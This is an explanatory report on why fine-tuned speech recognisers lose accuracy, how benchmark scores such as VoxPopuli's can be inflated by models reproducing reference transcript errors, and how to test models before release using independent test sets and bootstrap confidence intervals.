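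Wang and colleagues call the sudden failure "collapse", the recovery "repair", and the slow decline in Mandarin "drift". The loss on held-out data was a poor measure of how severe a collapse was. To try to locate the collapse within the model, they built hybrids with some layers from the original model and the rest from a partly fine-tuned one. The original and fine-tuned layers worked badly together during the collapse, but the worst-affected depth varied between models and from step to step. The mismatch had generally eased by the tenth step.

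The main experiment tested whether the drift is just a remnant of the collapse. One copy of the model, the teacher, trained normally. A second copy, the student, kept its original weights for ten steps and then received small fractions of the teacher's weight changes. Its own changes gradually replaced these, and from step 70 it trained normally. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM students avoided the sharp early collapse, but their recognition of Mandarin still got worse and moved towards the teacher's level.

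For these two models, a lasting loss of accuracy does not require an early collapse. Tests with learning-rate warm-up, which raises the step size gradually at the start of training, led to the same conclusion. Warm-up reduced the early errors in some runs and increased them in another, but the final error rates were similar with and without it. The cause of the drift remains unclear. The student trained on the same dialects with the same objective as the teacher, so any process that acts throughout training would fit the result. The evidence is also limited because the dialect recordings are private and each transfer experiment used a single seed.

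Longer training does not always cause more drift. Gündüz extended Whisper's fine-tuning on the 875-hour Turkish mixture from about a third of a pass through the data to a full pass. The gain over the base model on held-out speech from a training source grew from 6.18 to 8.08 points, while WER on FLEURS rose by only 0.09 points (95% interval −0.13 to +0.32). The mixture was much more varied than a set of five dialects, which may have limited the harm.

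### Which explanations compete?

The findings conflict most sharply over which part of the recogniser causes the loss. Training the encoder alone should be fairly safe if the decoder is responsible, but should not help much if the damage comes from changes to the encoder's features. In the voice-search transducer, training the encoder alone did slightly more harm than training the whole model, and Whisper showed a much larger difference in the same direction when López and colleagues adapted it to impaired speech with LoRA. In the same Spanish study, adapting the encoder side of Voxtral-Mini did little harm, and the serious loss came when LoRA also changed the language model. Wang and colleagues' models lost accuracy in Mandarin although their encoders were frozen. Neither part can therefore be the only source of the damage, which probably depends on the model and on what the new data lacks.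 For the Kazakh result, the decoder remains a reasonable guess, but the Spanish results for Whisper are a good reason to test the encoder as well.

Feature distortion and a specialised decoder can also occur together. In feature distortion, layers come to fit each other on familiar inputs but not on others, and this could happen inside a decoder as well as between an encoder and its output layer. The version that Kumar and colleagues proved is less likely to explain Whisper's loss of accuracy, because it depends on an untrained output layer.

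Gaps in the training data's coverage are compatible with all of these explanations, because they allow any of these causes to do lasting harm. The failures on silence and long recordings are examples of such gaps, and they show that the missing condition may be as simple as a two-second pause, which a description of the data as "broadcast speech" would not reveal. Drift describes when a loss develops, and the cause could be in any part of the network. The evidence on drift counts against the idea that a lasting loss must come from an early shock, so a smooth start to fine-tuning does not guarantee that the model has kept its other abilities.

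## Can a benchmark score improve without better transcription?

A benchmark score can improve without better transcription because word error rate (WER) only measures agreement with a reference transcript. If the transcript contains a mistake, a recogniser that makes the same mistake scores better than one that writes down what the speaker said. In August 2026, researchers at Hume AI reported that six of the 11 open models they tested reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors the researchers had flagged in VoxPopuli's transcripts. The same six had the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli. Most of them transcribed the same words correctly in other voices, so the study shows that their scores are inflated but not that they have lost any ability.

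Test sentences that leak into a language model's training text are another suspected source of false gains, but they had little measurable effect on WER in a controlled experiment. Learning a test set's transcription conventions can affect WER much more.

### Copying errors in the reference transcript

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for places where the audio contradicts the reference transcript or leaves the correct transcription ambiguous. VoxPopuli has many such places because its transcripts of parliamentary speeches contain many errors. In one example, the speaker says "in a role" but the transcript has "in a position".

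The team found these errors by running four recognisers and flagging a passage only when all four transcripts differed from the reference. This method found 1,113 errors in 745 clips, about 40% of the test set. Human annotators had already corrected a subset of the clips, and in that subset they had corrected 93% of the errors the method flagged. The four recognisers were also among the 11 models tested, so the team scored each of them only on errors identified using the other three.

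The six models with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the flagged errors. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or above reproduced at most 10%. The rates were higher for errors that human annotators had marked, at 38% to 52% for the six models and 7% to 19% for the rest. The models ranked in almost the same order. The annotators also corrected formatting that the panel had mostly ignored, which may explain part of the increase.

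Some link between copying and WER is inevitable, since every copied error is one fewer counted against the model. The flagged errors affect roughly 3% of the words in the reference transcripts, so even a perfect transcriber would have a WER of about 3%. On average, the six models copied 22% of the errors and the other five copied 5%. That difference accounts for about half a percentage point of WER (17% of 3 points). The two groups' WERs are at least 0.7 points apart, so the flagged errors probably explain only part of the gap.

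### Silenced numbers and changing spellings

In another test, Lebryk and colleagues replaced a spoken number with silence, such as the "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", and checked whether the model still wrote it. They chose numbers because they can rarely be guessed from context, and they silenced any other mention of the same number in the clip. On LibriSpeech, the top models recovered about 40% of the silenced numbers.

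A language model can guess some numbers from the surrounding text, so the team also measured how much the audio helped, which they call audio lift:

λ(r) = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x∅)] / |r|

Here r is the number as written in the reference, |r| is its length in characters, x is the recording with the number silenced, and x∅ is a silent recording of the same length. In both cases the model also receives the neighbouring words of the transcript. A positive λ means the rest of the audio made the missing number more probable.

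That can have an innocent explanation, because the rest of the audio includes the words after the gap. To rule this out, the team had synthetic voices read the same sentences. For Cohere Transcribe, an attention encoder-decoder, the average lift was 1.52 on the real recordings, 1.26 in synthetic copies of other VoxPopuli speakers' voices and 0.54 in a generic voice. For a two-character number such as "50", a lift of 1.52 would make the number about 21 times as probable, and a lift of 0.54 about three times as probable. The words were the same, so something in the sound of the original recordings must have helped. Whisper's lift was higher in the generic voice than on the real recordings, so synthetic speech isn't simply harder for every model to use.

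The evidence from silenced numbers is strong for Cohere Transcribe and much weaker for most other models. On comparable sets of sentences, Cohere Transcribe recovered 18.5% of the silenced numbers in VoxPopuli and 7.4% in new parliamentary recordings. Canary-Qwen recovered slightly fewer in VoxPopuli (5.1%) than in the new recordings (6.2%). Whisper, which copied the fewest reference errors, recovered 8.3% in VoxPopuli and 6.2% in the new recordings.

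The remaining test concerns alternative spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli transcripts always use "Mr", while LibriSpeech transcripts use "Mister". The switch rate is the lower of a model's match rates on the two corpora, so a model that always uses one spelling scores 0, and one that chooses at random can't be expected to exceed 0.5. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 0.5, which suggests that they could distinguish the two corpora by sound.

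Eight models also exceeded 0.5 on pairs such as "any one" and "anyone", both found in LibriSpeech. These models must have picked up differences between groups of recordings, or even single recordings, within one corpus. If the reference has "any one" and the model writes "anyone", the scoring software counts a substitution and a deletion, so choosing the right spelling can avoid two errors without recognising the speech any better.

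### Does the copying continue outside the benchmark?

Lebryk and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the voice, because a model that had simply learned to transcribe "role" as "position" would make that mistake in any voice. Cloned voices of VoxPopuli test speakers produced roughly as much copying as the original recordings, even though no sentence was cloned in its original speaker's voice. The models had therefore not just linked one speaker's voice to one transcript. In a generic voice, copying fell for many models, and it was below 2% for Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Granite and Parakeet.

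The team also collected new recordings and transcripts from the European Parliament in June 2026, after every model had finished training. They followed VoxPopuli's original procedure, and the new transcripts contained the same kinds of error. The table gives the percentage of flagged errors that each model reproduced under several conditions. For the last three columns, the team altered the original VoxPopuli clips or how the model processed them.

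| Model | VoxPopuli test | New recordings | Audio cut to the error | Conversation appended | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21 | 17 | 12 | 3 | n/a |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | n/a |
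| Moonshine | 6 | 10 | 7 | 4 | n/a |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4 | 13 | 5 | 3 | n/a |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 14 | 6 | 4 | n/a |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | n/a |

On the new recordings, the gap between the two groups' average copying rates shrank from 17 points to 4. But Phi-4's rate did not fall at all. Four of the five models that had copied little on VoxPopuli copied more on the new recordings, which they couldn't have trained on. Some agreement with wrong transcripts must therefore have a cause other than benchmark optimisation, such as a phrase that is hard to hear.

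Trimming the audio to the error and about one word on either side also reduced copying in the six models. They could usually recognise the words correctly when the audio included little context.

When the team appended eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the VoxPopuli recordings, Cohere Transcribe's copying fell from 30% to 6%, and four of the other models in the group showed similar falls. Appending another VoxPopuli clip made no difference. The team then appended VoxPopuli audio to sentences read in synthetic copies of the new speakers' voices. This raised copying in the same five models by 4 to 10 points compared with appending other audio of the same length. Granite's copying hardly changed in either experiment.

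Later audio can have this effect because the encoder uses the whole clip when it converts each part of it into frames. To find the change inside the encoder, the team compared its average internal values for 22 clips with a VoxPopuli ending and the same clips with a different ending. The difference between the two averages gave a direction d, which they scaled to length 1. They could then remove that direction from the encoder's values h at one layer:

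h′ = h − (h · d)d

This nearly ended the copying in Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, and reduced it by about a third in Granite. It did nothing in Phi-4, and in Higgs Audio it either did nothing or spoiled the output. Adding the direction while a model transcribed generic voices increased copying, though the effect was smaller. In Canary-Qwen, for example, copying rose from 1% to 11%. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

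Removing the direction also made the models more accurate on these clips, reducing WER against the corrected transcripts by 25% to 40%. Their benchmark scores still got worse, because WER against VoxPopuli's own transcripts went up.

Adding noise to existing recordings did not stop every model from copying. Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB almost stopped the copying in Canary-Qwen and Parakeet and greatly reduced it in Higgs Audio, but Cohere Transcribe's rate stayed at 29%, and Granite and Phi-4 also continued to copy. A noisy version of VoxPopuli would therefore still overstate how well some models transcribe.

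### An inflated score without a demonstrated loss

Many speeches in VoxPopuli open with "thank you, Mr President", but the dataset's transcripts systematically leave this out. When Lebryk and colleagues played whole clips, five of the six high-copying models never wrote the phrase, and the sixth, Higgs Audio, wrote it 6% of the time. When they played only the opening words, the six models wrote it in 67% to 100% of cases. Phi-4 never included the phrase in its English transcripts of the full clips, but included it in 61% of its Spanish translations of them.

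The models can evidently recognise the phrase, but they omit it when the recording resembles VoxPopuli. Benchmark optimisation therefore differs from acoustic narrowing, which is a real loss of accuracy on other speech. The study gives no evidence of such a loss, but it can't rule one out because it did not compare the 11 models with their earlier versions. Someone choosing a recogniser by its VoxPopuli score would still be misled, because part of that score reflects behaviour that doesn't help elsewhere.

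The study also does not establish how the models acquired this behaviour, or show that anyone trained on test recordings. VoxPopuli's training portion probably has the same transcription habits as its test portion, so a model could learn to drop the opening thanks from data that developers are free to use. Choosing between finished models by their benchmark scores could have a similar effect. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion, but the high-copying models copied errors no more often for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%).

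The team suggests that the amount of training data may matter. Qwen3-ASR was trained on 40 million hours of audio, while most of the high-copying models were trained on less than one million. With so few models and so many other differences between them, this is only a hypothesis.

Hume AI sells speech products and has its own benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Hume's benchmark and used an early version of these tests to argue for test sets that developers can't see. None of the 11 models is Hume's. The team has published its code, so other researchers can check the central result on the public VoxPopuli recordings.

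### Test sentences in a language model's training text

LibriSpeech's sentences come from public-domain books, and many of Common Voice's come from Wikipedia. Developers use both sources to train language models, so a recogniser built on a language model may already have been trained on the test transcripts. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched for these sentences in the Pile, a large public text collection used to train several language models. They found the books behind 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test utterances, or 62%. For Common Voice in English, they found 10,388 of 32,796, or 32%.

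To measure the effect, the team trained language models from scratch, in pairs. Both models in a pair trained for the same number of steps, but the text for one of them included 82 books that contain LibriSpeech test or development sentences. The team then built a recogniser around each model with the SLAM-ASR design, training only the projector. These are the WERs, in per cent, for the largest language models, with 6.9 billion weights, averaged over five training runs:

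| LibriSpeech test sentences | Books left out | Books included |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, in the 82 books | 3.94 | 3.50 |
| Clean, not in the books | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Other, in the 82 books | 6.85 | 6.97 |
| Other, not in the books | 6.88 | 6.89 |

Contamination made no consistent difference to WER. On the clean test set, the contaminated recogniser did better on the leaked sentences, but it improved almost as much on sentences that had not leaked. On the harder set, it did slightly worse on the leaked sentences. Across both test sets and the two development sets, the average improvement was 0.18 points on leaked sentences and 0.31 points on the others. If the leak were inflating the score, one would expect the leaked sentences to show the larger improvement.

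The contaminated recogniser gave the leaked sentences a higher probability than the uncontaminated one did. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the difference was usually too small to change which candidate transcript ranked highest.

The effect could be larger in commercial systems, because the language models in this experiment were trained on only 30 billion tokens and their weights stayed fixed while the team built the recognisers. In separate text-only tests, the bias towards leaked sentences was strongest in the largest model, and it was stronger in a model trained on the books twice than in one trained on them once. Training on more text overall did not weaken this bias. Still, the direct evidence is that leaked text alone changes WER very little.

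### Matching a test set's transcription habits

A recogniser's score can also change by many points depending on whether its training transcripts follow the same conventions as the test transcripts. Swiss German is an extreme case, because the recogniser has to turn dialect speech into Standard German text, which is partly a translation task. For "in the north of France", the reference might use "im Norden Frankreichs" while the model outputs "im Norden von Frankreich". Both are correct, but the difference raises WER.

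Akeret fine-tuned Whisper models mainly on broadcast subtitles and tested them on speakers who had read Standard German sentences and said them aloud in dialect. The reference transcripts kept the wording of the written sentences. The best fully fine-tuned model had a word error rate (WER) of 25.6%. A rule-based program sorted its 5,750 outputs by whether they contained real mistakes or only differed in wording. Counting only the errors in outputs with real mistakes gave a content WER of 13.8%, so nearly half of the original WER came from outputs that Akeret considers acceptable.

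The adjusted figure is a rough estimate. Akeret checked the program on only 60 outputs, and 40% of those it had labelled partly wrong differed only in style. Correcting for these mistakes would lower the content WER to 8.5%, but 60 examples are too few for a precise correction. Akeret also compares the 13.8% with the ordinary WERs of other Swiss German systems, 17.1% and 17.5%. This comparison is unfair because the other systems' scores still count differences in style as errors.

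A more important gap is that Akeret gives no content WER for the unmodified Whisper. Fine-tuning lowered ordinary WER from 28.6% to 25.6%, but without that figure, the three-point gain could reflect better recognition of dialect, wording closer to the references, or both.

To see how far WER could fall without real skill in the dialect, Akeret fine-tuned the unmodified Whisper on the test set itself. On 200 of the test clips, WER fell from 25.7% to 13.9%. Phi-4 Multimodal reached 3.9% after similar training, though Akeret describes that experiment as preliminary. The strongest model fine-tuned without the test set improved much less when trained on it, to 20.9%, so a ranking made after this training would have put that model last.

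The experiment doesn't establish Akeret's conclusion that the benchmark mainly measures how well a model matches its conventions, because a model trained on the test clips can memorise whole sentences as well as learn those conventions. Training on half of the collection and testing on the other half, with no sentence in both, would separate the two effects. The result does show how much a score can improve when the training data includes both the test recordings and their transcripts, whereas leaked text alone has a tiny effect.

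### The Open ASR Leaderboard's private test sets

The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks English recognisers by their average WER on eight public test sets, including VoxPopuli. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some models have trained on the test recordings. They use several sets partly so that an unusually good result on one will stand out.

Averaging also limits how much any one set can distort the overall score. If copying VoxPopuli's transcript errors cut a model's error rate on that set by half a point, its average would fall by about 0.06 points. That is enough to change the order of the top three systems, which were 0.05 points apart in March 2026. It would explain very little of the two-point gap between the leader and Whisper large-v3, unless similar gains occurred on the other sets.

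Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes 11 private test sets that the leaderboard's maintainers added in May 2026. The data vendors Appen and DataoceanAI supplied the sets, which contain about 30 hours of scripted and conversational English from speakers with American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. Developers submit a model, and the maintainers run it on the private recordings.

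The leaderboard gives averages for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, but no scores for individual sets. The maintainers withhold these so that developers can't raise their average by working on one vendor's data or one accent. But this also means outsiders can't tell which recordings caused a poor result or check the transcripts for errors. The private set on the Turkish leaderboard has the same problem.

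The main ranking still excludes the private sets unless users switch them on. Appen reports that including them moves Zoom's Scribe v1 up three places to first, with an average WER of 6.24%, while Granite Speech 4.1 leads the public-only ranking with 5.33%. This doesn't prove that Granite's public score was inflated, because the private sets also contain a different mix of accents and speaking styles.

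Wei Chu, a researcher at the speech company Olewave, objected in a comment on the announcement that both vendors also sell training data to speech recognition developers. A customer could do well on the private sets because its training recordings resemble them. Chu urged caution about mixing such data into the evaluation and asked for a way to propose open datasets whose creators have no sales teams.

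The maintainers agreed and said this was why the default average left out the private sets. They also pointed Chu to the leaderboard's process for proposing datasets. Hugging Face has asked the vendors not to give the test data to their clients, but acknowledges that similar data could still help a model on the corresponding test set. The maintainers hope that using more than one vendor will balance out any advantage, though a developer who buys from both would have an advantage on all 11 sets. Leaving the private sets out of the default ranking avoids rewarding the vendors' customers, but developers can still reach the top by optimising for the public tests.

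## How can the loss be detected before a model is released?

Developers can detect the loss by running the fine-tuned model and its unmodified base on the same recordings, including some from sources not used for training or model selection. Held-out recordings from the training sources are not enough. In the Turkish project, one fine-tuned model did better than its base on such recordings but worse on an independent test. When two models differ by only half a point, a small test set or a change of decoder can also change which one scores better, so the comparison needs fixed settings and an estimate of its uncertainty.

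### A test procedure

The first two steps come before anyone looks at the new model's results.

1. Run the unmodified base model on every test recording and save its transcripts. If another team has published a score for the same model and test set, check that the new score is close to it. Decide at this point how large a loss, and on which tests, would stop the release.
2. Fix the decoder settings, the recognition software and the text normaliser, and use them unchanged for both models.
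3. Test the target domain with speakers and sentences that do not occur in the training data. Repeated sentences made one of Agarwal and Zesch's German models look far more accurate than it was.
4. Test on at least two independent test sets. Use one to choose between candidate models and keep the other for the final check, because a test set that has influenced the choice is no longer independent.
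5. Make degraded copies of the independent recordings by adding noise, room reverberation and the kind of compression that users' audio will go through. Test both models on each condition and on combinations of them.
6. Calculate results separately for each domain and each group of speakers.
7. Add clips with no speech, clips that begin with a few seconds of silence, and recordings several minutes long. Ordinary test clips can miss both the text that Akeret's model invented during silence and the failures on long audio that Chiu and colleagues found.
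8. Count insertions, deletions and substitutions separately, as well as the overall word error rate (WER).

A rule for stopping a release needs to include a test set from a source that supplied no training data. Gündüz set a release rule before training the recovery model, which was Whisper large-v3 fine-tuned on 875 hours of varied Turkish speech to avoid the earlier losses. To be accepted, the model had to beat the unmodified large-v3 on held-out YouTube speech and lose no more than 0.3 points on synthetic news. Both test sets came from collections that also supplied training data, so a model with a serious loss on all other speech could have passed. Gündüz also scored the model on the Turkish FLEURS test but left that test out of the rule so that it would not influence which model was chosen. With a second independent test set, Gündüz could have used one in the rule and kept the other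 out of model selection.

An average can hide a large failure, so it is important to break down the results. Ayllon and colleagues measured the WER of 40 recognisers on each of four kinds of difficult English speech. ElevenLabs Scribe, a commercial system, did best on accented, emotional and noisy speech, while the openly released Qwen3-ASR did best on conversation. WERs were higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers, and among selected systems the gap ranged from 2.15 points for Scribe to 8.04 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, another commercial system. The accented set has only ten clips for each of 23 accents, which may be enough to compare broad groups but is too few to judge a single accent.

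The developer should compare the fine-tuned model's word error rate (WER) for each group with the base model's WER for the same group. The gap in WER between two groups is a poor substitute, because it can shrink when the model gets worse for the group that had the lower WER.

Rankings can also stay similar overall but change near the top, where it matters. Gündüz ranked 18 recognisers by their WER on a public set of Turkish media speech, then again on noisy, compressed FLEURS recordings. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, but the leader on media speech fell to fifth and the unmodified Whisper large-v3 rose to second.

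Testers need to count insertions separately because a model that outputs sentences nobody said can have the same WER as one that misses words. WER is undefined on a clip with no speech because the reference has no words to divide by. For these clips, testers can report the share that produce any output and the number of invented words.

Testers sometimes exclude transcripts in which the decoder gets stuck repeating itself. On the Turkish grid, Gündüz excluded any transcript with more than twice as many insertions as the reference had words, and applied this rule to every model. It removed only two of 12,000 transcripts. Putting them back widened two of the five intervals, but every fine-tuned model still did worse than the base model. Results with and without the exclusion belong in a release report, since users would see the repeated text.

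### Why a same-source test set misleads

Gündüz used three in-house sets of 120 clips each to choose between the Turkish models during development. The broadcast set was meant to stand in for the leaderboard's private noisy recordings, but its clips came from an in-house collection that also supplied training data. The table shows WERs, in per cent, for the fine-tuned model that had the most varied training mixture and for its base, Whisper large-v3-turbo.

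| Test set | Fine-tuned model | Base |
|---|---|---|
| In-house medical | 3.00 | 3.41 |
| In-house media | 10.98 | 12.68 |
| In-house broadcast | 7.52 | 8.00 |
| Independent grid, all 20 conditions | 12.24 | 10.92 |

The fine-tuned model improved on every in-house test, so a developer who saw only those results would have released it. But it made 12% more errors than its base model on the independent grid.

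A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same gaps, so it can't reveal a loss on speech that the training data lacks. Adding more clips from that source reduces only the random error in the score. The held-out YouTube set had 4,181 clips, about 35 times as many as each of the smaller sets, and the final recovery model scored 3.27 points better on it than its base model did (95% interval 2.89 to 3.67). But the two models scored about the same on the Turkish FLEURS test.

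That second result is compatible with the YouTube score, because the model may well have improved at YouTube speech without improving at read sentences. But the YouTube score doesn't justify expecting the same three-point gain, or any gain, for users whose speech comes from elsewhere.

These comparisons show that testing on clips held back from a training source isn't enough to detect the loss, but they can't show that the shared source caused the disagreement. The in-house sets and FLEURS also differ in speakers, topics and recording conditions, and most of the grid is artificially degraded. With only 120 clips, chance could explain some of the in-house lead. On the clean FLEURS recordings alone, the interval for this model's deficit runs from −0.54 to +2.42 points, so the model may not do worse on them.

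The scoring differed too. The in-house figures are averages of each clip's WER, whereas the grid uses corpus WER, which is the total number of errors divided by the total number of words. Suppose a model makes one error in a one-word clip and one in a 19-word clip. The average of the two clips' WERs is 52.6%, but the corpus WER is 10%. A model that improves mostly on very short clips can look much better by the first measure than by the second.

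Researchers would need two test sets with the same sentences, speaking style and noise levels to isolate the effect of the source, one from the training collection and one recorded by a separate team. Gündüz did not have such a pair and makes no causal claim.

A study of Kazakh speech recognition by Yeshpanov, which Gündüz discusses, supports the same conclusion. Yeshpanov chose models using Common Voice and FLEURS recordings. The configuration with the best FLEURS score, a WER of 7.1%, had a WER of 13.8% on KSC2, a corpus not used to choose the models. A model trained on KSC2 reached 9.3%. This is evidence that choosing models on recordings from the same sources as their training data can favour the wrong model for other speech. It is not evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse, because the comparison is not with the unmodified base model.

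Independent recordings can be hard to find. Gündüz had no separate Turkish corpus of similar size, and FLEURS was not fully independent for the recovery model because its development recordings were used to decide when to stop training. That would tend to favour the fine-tuned model, so a tie on FLEURS doesn't guarantee a tie on speech from an unrelated source.

### The paired bootstrap

A fine-tuned model might do worse than its base only because a few recordings in the test set happen to suit it poorly. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two models would vary across similar test sets by repeatedly drawing new sets from the existing one.

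1. For each utterance, list the number of words in the reference and the number of errors each model made.
2. Draw utterances at random until the new set has as many as the original. Each utterance goes back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both models' corpus WERs on the new set.
4. Subtract the base model's WER from the fine-tuned model's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, such as 10,000.
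6. Sort the differences and read off the middle 95%. With 10,000 draws, the limits are roughly the 250th and 9,750th values.

The quantity in step 4, in the notation of Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, is

ΔW = Σ (eₛᴮ − eₛᴬ) / Σ mₛ

Here mₛ is the number of words in utterance s, and eₛᴬ and eₛᴮ are the numbers of errors that the base and fine-tuned models, respectively, made on it. A positive ΔW means the fine-tuned model is worse.

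The following example uses five invented utterances of 20 words each.

| Utterance | Base errors | Fine-tuned errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | +3 |

On these 100 words, the base model has a WER of 10% and the fine-tuned model 13%, a loss of 3 points. Suppose the first draw picks utterances 2, 2, 4, 5 and 1. The base model then has 11 errors and the fine-tuned model 15, a difference of +4 points. If the next draw picks 5, 5, 5, 1 and 3, the base model has 11 errors and the fine-tuned model 9, a difference of −2 points.

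Five utterances allow only 3,125 (5⁵) equally likely draws, so a computer can go through them all. The middle 95% of the differences run from −2 to +7 points. The fine-tuned model does worse in 86% of the draws, but the interval includes zero, so this test set is too small to establish a loss.

Each round must score both models on the same drawn utterances. Utterance 4 is hard for both, so drawing it twice raises both WERs but hardly affects the difference between them. Drawing a separate set for each model would, in this example, make the spread of the differences nearly twice as wide.

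The method works with any score (*Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, 2022), so a tester can also calculate an interval for the change in insertions. Bisani and Ney described the method's use in speech recognition in 2004, and RWTH Aachen's free program *BootLog* does the calculation.

When one model is tested on two groups of speakers, the results can't be paired because each group has its own recordings. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) uses bootstrap intervals for this comparison too, and counts a difference in WER, for example between women and men, as significant if its interval excludes zero.

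If researchers collected 100 test sets of the same kind and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true difference. Such an interval does not show whether a gain will carry over to other kinds of speech. The interval from the 4,181 YouTube clips was narrow and well above zero, but the gain vanished on FLEURS.

### Utterances that share a speaker

The ordinary bootstrap gives confidence intervals that are too narrow because it treats utterances as independent, when a recogniser that makes many errors on one sentence from a speaker will often make many on the next. Liu and Peng instead resample whole blocks, such as all the utterances from one speaker or one conversation.

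The first test of the method used simulated errors for 3,000 utterances, with a true difference of half a point between two systems. When the utterances came in blocks of 30 with strongly correlated errors (a correlation setting of 0.4), the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true difference only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for the blockwise intervals. Even at a correlation setting of 0.05, the ordinary intervals contained it only 78% of the time.

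The simulation generated the two systems' errors separately, but real recognisers tend to fail on the same difficult recordings, so the results on real speech are a better guide to the size of the problem. For 25,741 utterances from AMI meetings, the ordinary interval for an improvement was −1.94 to −1.67 points, and the blockwise interval was about twice as wide, at −2.09 to −1.51. On a set of conversations, the blockwise interval was about one and a half times as wide as the ordinary one. Both improvements were still clear with the wider intervals, but a smaller one might not have been.

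Gündüz applied the same principle to the Turkish grid by drawing utterances and keeping all 20 versions of each together. The 2,000 recordings contain only 100 different utterances, so treating every recording as independent would have made the results look much more certain than they were. For the other intervals, however, Gündüz drew single utterances. If many of the 4,181 YouTube clips share speakers or videos, the interval for that set is too narrow, though probably not by enough to cast doubt on a three-point gain.

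When block labels are unavailable, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) offers a way to estimate the blocks from the evaluation data before sampling them.

### Testing many domains

When a test covers many domains, the tester can apply the Bonferroni correction, as Gündüz did for the six sources of Kazakh speech. In a bootstrap, the correction for m comparisons widens the interval, moving its limits from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to the percentiles 2.5/m and 100 − 2.5/m. With six comparisons and 10,000 draws, the limits are roughly the 42nd and 9,958th sorted values. With 20 comparisons, 10,000 draws are still workable because about 12 values lie beyond each limit, but 1,000 draws would leave only about one.

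The correction reduces false alarms but makes real losses easier to miss. The estimated loss on Kazakh talk shows was more than twice that on television news, but only the television loss remained statistically significant after the correction, because its estimate was more precise. The talk-show result is therefore a reason to collect more talk-show recordings, and it would be a mistake for a developer to treat it as a pass.

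A test can fail to find a loss without showing that any loss is small. A better rule for release is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check whether the whole interval for the loss lies below it. If the limit is one point, a model with an interval from −0.3 to +0.6 passes, but one with an interval from −2 to +3 fails, even though both intervals include zero.

### Variation between training runs

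A bootstrap over utterances treats both models as fixed. If a developer fine-tunes again with a different seed, the new model will make somewhat different errors, and the bootstrap cannot measure that variation. The only direct way to measure it is to fine-tune several times with different seeds.

Gündüz did this in the Kazakh comparison of Whisper and MMS. Whisper's loss had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points across three runs, while the interval over utterances for one run was about two points wide. The choice of test recordings therefore added much more uncertainty than the variation between runs, though three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. The recovery model was trained only once, so it is unclear whether the same recipe would tie on FLEURS again.

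A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how the exact weights that users will receive perform, and testing those weights is enough. Variation between training runs matters when a team claims that its training method is safe, or when it retrains the model later and relies on the earlier test.

### How sample size and decoding change the verdict

On all 715 utterances in the Turkish FLEURS test set, the recovery model and its base, the unmodified Whisper large-v3, performed about equally. Gündüz's text and results table disagree about which was very slightly ahead, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so the result does not show that either model is better. The recovery model seemed better on a smaller test, the clean versions of the 100 FLEURS utterances in the Turkish grid, where its WER was 5.91% against 6.37% for the base.

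The apparent win came from a difference of very few words. If the 100 utterances averaged 20 words each, 0.46 points would be about nine words out of 2,000. The small sample was also unusually easy, since large-v3 had a higher WER, 8.26%, on the full test.

A larger test narrows the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many independent utterances, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. *Optimizing Speech Recognition Evaluation Using Stratified Sampling* recommends using the variation in existing test data to choose the size of a new set. For example, the interval for the Turkish model with the varied mixture extends about 1.5 points either side of the middle on the 100 clean utterances. Reducing that to half a point would take about nine times as many utterances, or roughly 900.

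The decoding method can affect WER as much as the model does. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token at each step, whereas beam search keeps several partial transcripts, five in this case, and picks the best complete one at the end. On the 715 FLEURS utterances, switching from beam search to greedy decoding raised WER by 0.22 points for the base model and by 0.37 points for a recovery model trained for about three times as long. With beam search held fixed, the extra training had no clear effect. Gündüz had first tested the longer-trained model with greedy decoding and attributed its worse FLEURS result to the extra training, but withdrew that explanation after separating the two changes.

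The effect was much larger on the held-out YouTube speech. With one software package and beam search, the base model had a WER of 20.28% and the recovery model 17.01%, a gain of 3.27 points. With another package and greedy decoding, the figures were 22.40% and 16.22%, a gain of 6.18 points. The reported gain nearly doubled with the same weights and clips. Because the software and decoding method both changed, the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

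The tie on FLEURS held in both software packages when both used beam search. Both 95% intervals for the difference lie within half a point of zero, which is more useful to a developer than knowing only that the difference was not significant.

### Speech Robust Bench

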